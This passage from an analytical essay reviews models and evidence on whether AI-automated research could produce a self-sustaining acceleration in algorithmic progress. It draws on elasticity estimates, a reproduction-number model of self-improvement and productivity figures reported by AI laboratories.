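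The median case, with *r* at 1.2, is similar. Each doubling of software at first raises the pace by only about 3.5%. If the distance to the limits is 11 orders of magnitude, or about 73 doublings of software as Davidson and Houlden measure it, *r* drops below 1 after 12 doublings. By then, roughly four months have passed and the pace has risen by about a quarter. The pace then falls, and total progress over the year is close to what a constant eightfold speed-up would give.

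The initial speed-up therefore affects the one-year forecast more than *r* does, and it is sensitive to the compute limit. Davidson and Houlden set σ at 1, which puts no ceiling on the speed-up. In Davidson's formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, 900 times as much labour gives a speed-up of 4.8×, too little to reach three years of progress in one year without further acceleration. With ρ = −0.2, the value for which Forethought puts the ceiling at about 30×, the same increase in labour gives 10×.

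Two variants of the simulation address other objections. In one, a laboratory must retrain its models faster as progress accelerates, which uses up one doubling of software for every doubling of the pace. This hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before fully automating it, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden gave this variant a higher *r* and a greater distance to the limits because it starts from earlier software, so the increase does not mean that gradual automation itself makes such rapid progress more likely.

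Ho estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is lower than these results suggest. Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of progress, so their model would put the probability of five orders of magnitude between 18% and 57%. But their probabilities assume that AI has already automated all AI research and that nothing, such as legal review or pauses for safety checks, delays the work. Those assumptions may explain much of the gap.

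### Before research is fully automated

AI systems today can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two ways they can improve. Greater capability lets them do a larger share of tasks, and greater efficiency lets them produce more research from each unit of compute on tasks they can already do. Neither kind of improvement can sustain an intelligence explosion alone.

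Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks and AI can do five of them. If efficiency rises without limit, those five take almost no time, but people still have to do the other five, so research becomes at most twice as fast. If AI instead learns to do all ten without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same compute over twice as many tasks, so each gets half as much. A self-sustaining explosion needs both kinds of progress, and they have to be fast enough together. The model leaves out experiments, which may be scarce and which neither kind of progress necessarily makes more plentiful.

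Faster progress can also remain confined to part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code that a program can check, from the broad capabilities that matter to most of the economy. AI systems could keep getting better at making training efficient without getting much better at, say, judging which research direction to pursue. Measured algorithmic efficiency might then accelerate while its effects outside the laboratory did not.

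### Measuring the loop with current data

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough. In their analysis, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is above 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The first elasticity is *r*, the second is how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

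They take *r* to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly 3× a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many benchmarks on one scale. The index has risen by about 4.5 points for every doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With *r* at 1, progress accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15% per point.

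Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent. Early studies of such tools found no clear benefit. Staff surveyed for the system card (Anthropic's published report) on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If research effort quadrupled over the 16 points, each point added about 9%, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it.

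Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, because they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate and because labour is only one input to research. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic gives labour a weight of 0.55. With that weight, four times as much labour and unchanged compute would give only 2.1 times the effort, or about 5% a point. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, because the latest models help researchers far more than those of early 2025 did.

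The 15% threshold is equally uncertain, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Assumed yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pre-training, small runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (pre-training, frontier runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (the value Cunningham and colleagues use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess, all training) | 2.1 | 7% |

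At 10× a year, the observed 9% would already exceed the threshold, but the more cautious 5% would not. At the small-run rate, which may be more relevant on fixed hardware, both fall far short of the threshold. Every row also assumes that research inputs grew 3× a year. A rate that includes better data and post-training should be compared with spending on those too, which would lower *r* further.

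This calculation has no separate term for the benefit of experiments needing less compute. Cunningham and colleagues' model includes a direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on further improvements in it, which they describe as the effect of existing ideas on new ones, which may get easier or harder to find. Since the model measures experiment compute in chips rather than in experiments, any benefit from needing less compute per experiment must be part of that effect. The historical value of *r* therefore already includes this benefit, and adding η to the 15% calculation would count it twice. For the same reason, the calibration cannot show whether the pass-through is high or low.

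Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the middle quantity, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on inference (running AI systems) by a number that describes how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies. Estimates from 2023 put this number at about 0.15 to 0.3 on the index's scale. At those values, inference would have to take between half and all of the research budget to reach 15%. They have no data on that share but think it is still low, which would put laboratories much further from the threshold than they appear from the 9% figure. But one point on the index may be worth more now than it was in 2023.

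They also consider a second loop, in which AI systems make inference more efficient, allowing a laboratory to run more automated researchers and speed up research on training. This loop could push a laboratory over the threshold even if the main one fell short. They think it is currently weak, because in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents stopped finding much after spending a few thousand dollars. In one informal model, this happens because agents quickly find the easy improvements. The loop may be stronger on a laboratory's own, less polished code.

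### Amplification without speed, and speed without amplification

Progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adapts an idea from epidemiology to explain the difference. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In his model, an improvement in AI is self-amplifying if it leads, through the next generation of AI systems, to a further improvement larger than itself. He calls the ratio the recursive reproduction number, and it equals

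gain × share transmitted / hardening.

The gain is how much a more capable AI system could raise research productivity. The share transmitted is how much of that gain reaches the next model after testing, integration and training. Hardening is the rate at which further improvements become more difficult. Scarce experiments reduce the share transmitted, because a good idea that nobody has the compute to test does not improve the next model. Burtsev notes that limits on experimental capacity may tighten as research speeds up, and the share transmitted could then fall just as automation became most productive.

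In the simplest version of the model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because gains arrive faster but further gains also become harder to find faster. A laboratory can therefore improve very quickly with a reproduction number below 1. The number can also pass 1 long before anyone notices, because near that threshold each improvement is only slightly larger than the last.

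The delay between generations also limits how fast progress can accelerate. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next generation of AI researchers, the extra progress can grow by at most about 2.3× a year, however fast the research is. Shorter training runs would raise that limit, which is one reason Eth and Davidson's argument about training time matters.

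Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that differ only in the size of the gain. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 50% of the way to the limit of the current research approach and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 80%. He sets the scenario without feedback to reach AGI in 24 years, roughly in line with surveys of experts.

| Scenario | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
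|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| Weak amplification | 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| Temporary take-off | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The smooth-scaling scenario never comes near self-amplification, yet it reaches ASI 22 years earlier than the scenario without feedback. In the weak scenario, amplification ends well before AGI, but the head start lasts. In every case, hardening eventually pushes the reproduction number below 1, because progress in the model approaches a fixed limit. Burtsev points out that a new research approach could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

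The years are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour and no data yet exist to estimate them. Burtsev also assumes that the share transmitted rises with capability, which favours acceleration. If experiments became the limit, the share would fall, and the periods of amplification would be shorter or might not occur.

The model also covers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither can sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A calculation for a single company, like the one by Cunningham and colleagues, could therefore miss an acceleration across the whole field. Shared findings also save experiment compute, since one laboratory does not have to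 repeat all of the other's failed trials. Secrecy between competitors would weaken this effect.

### What the laboratories report

AI laboratories report large increases in what AI contributes, mostly measured by output or staff opinion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers on choices that arise in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, well below the 4× that Anthropic's staff reported.

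None of these figures measures how fast algorithms improve. Code is only one part of research, and more code does not help if experiments are the limit. Even if an eightfold rise in merged code meant eight times as much research labour, the formula with a weight of 0.55 on labour would make progress 3.1 times as fast with compute unchanged. On tests of AI research skills, models generally did better on optimisation problems than people given eight to 40 hours per problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

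OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. It is also a very large increase in an input. The share must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot grow 100-fold again. If some of the recent speed-up came from moving compute to agents, that part will stop when the laboratory reaches the best division between agents and experiments.

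The closest thing to a direct measurement is METR's assessment that scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If software had previously produced half of the progress and the contribution from hardware did not change, software progress would now be about 2.8 times as fast as before. That is within Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up from full automation, although Anthropic's research is not fully automated. However, one year is too short to tell whether the pace rose once or keeps rising.

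A few months earlier, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had concluded that it was too early to tell. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later with much stronger hacking abilities. Todd thought this might be the start of an acceleration led by Anthropic, particularly on tasks that agents carry out. But Mythos was one data point, and its gains could also have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic might not be able to sustain. METR later judged that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, which answers part of Todd's objection but leaves Tadepalli's point about research compute unresolved.

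Forecasts of acceleration vary about as much as the models do. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) gave a median chance of 8% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experts gave 20%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor. These are different events, and neither requires acceleration on fixed hardware. An AI system might build its successor without people but still need more and more chips to make each successor better than the last, and the growth of effective compute could triple because laboratories bought chips faster.
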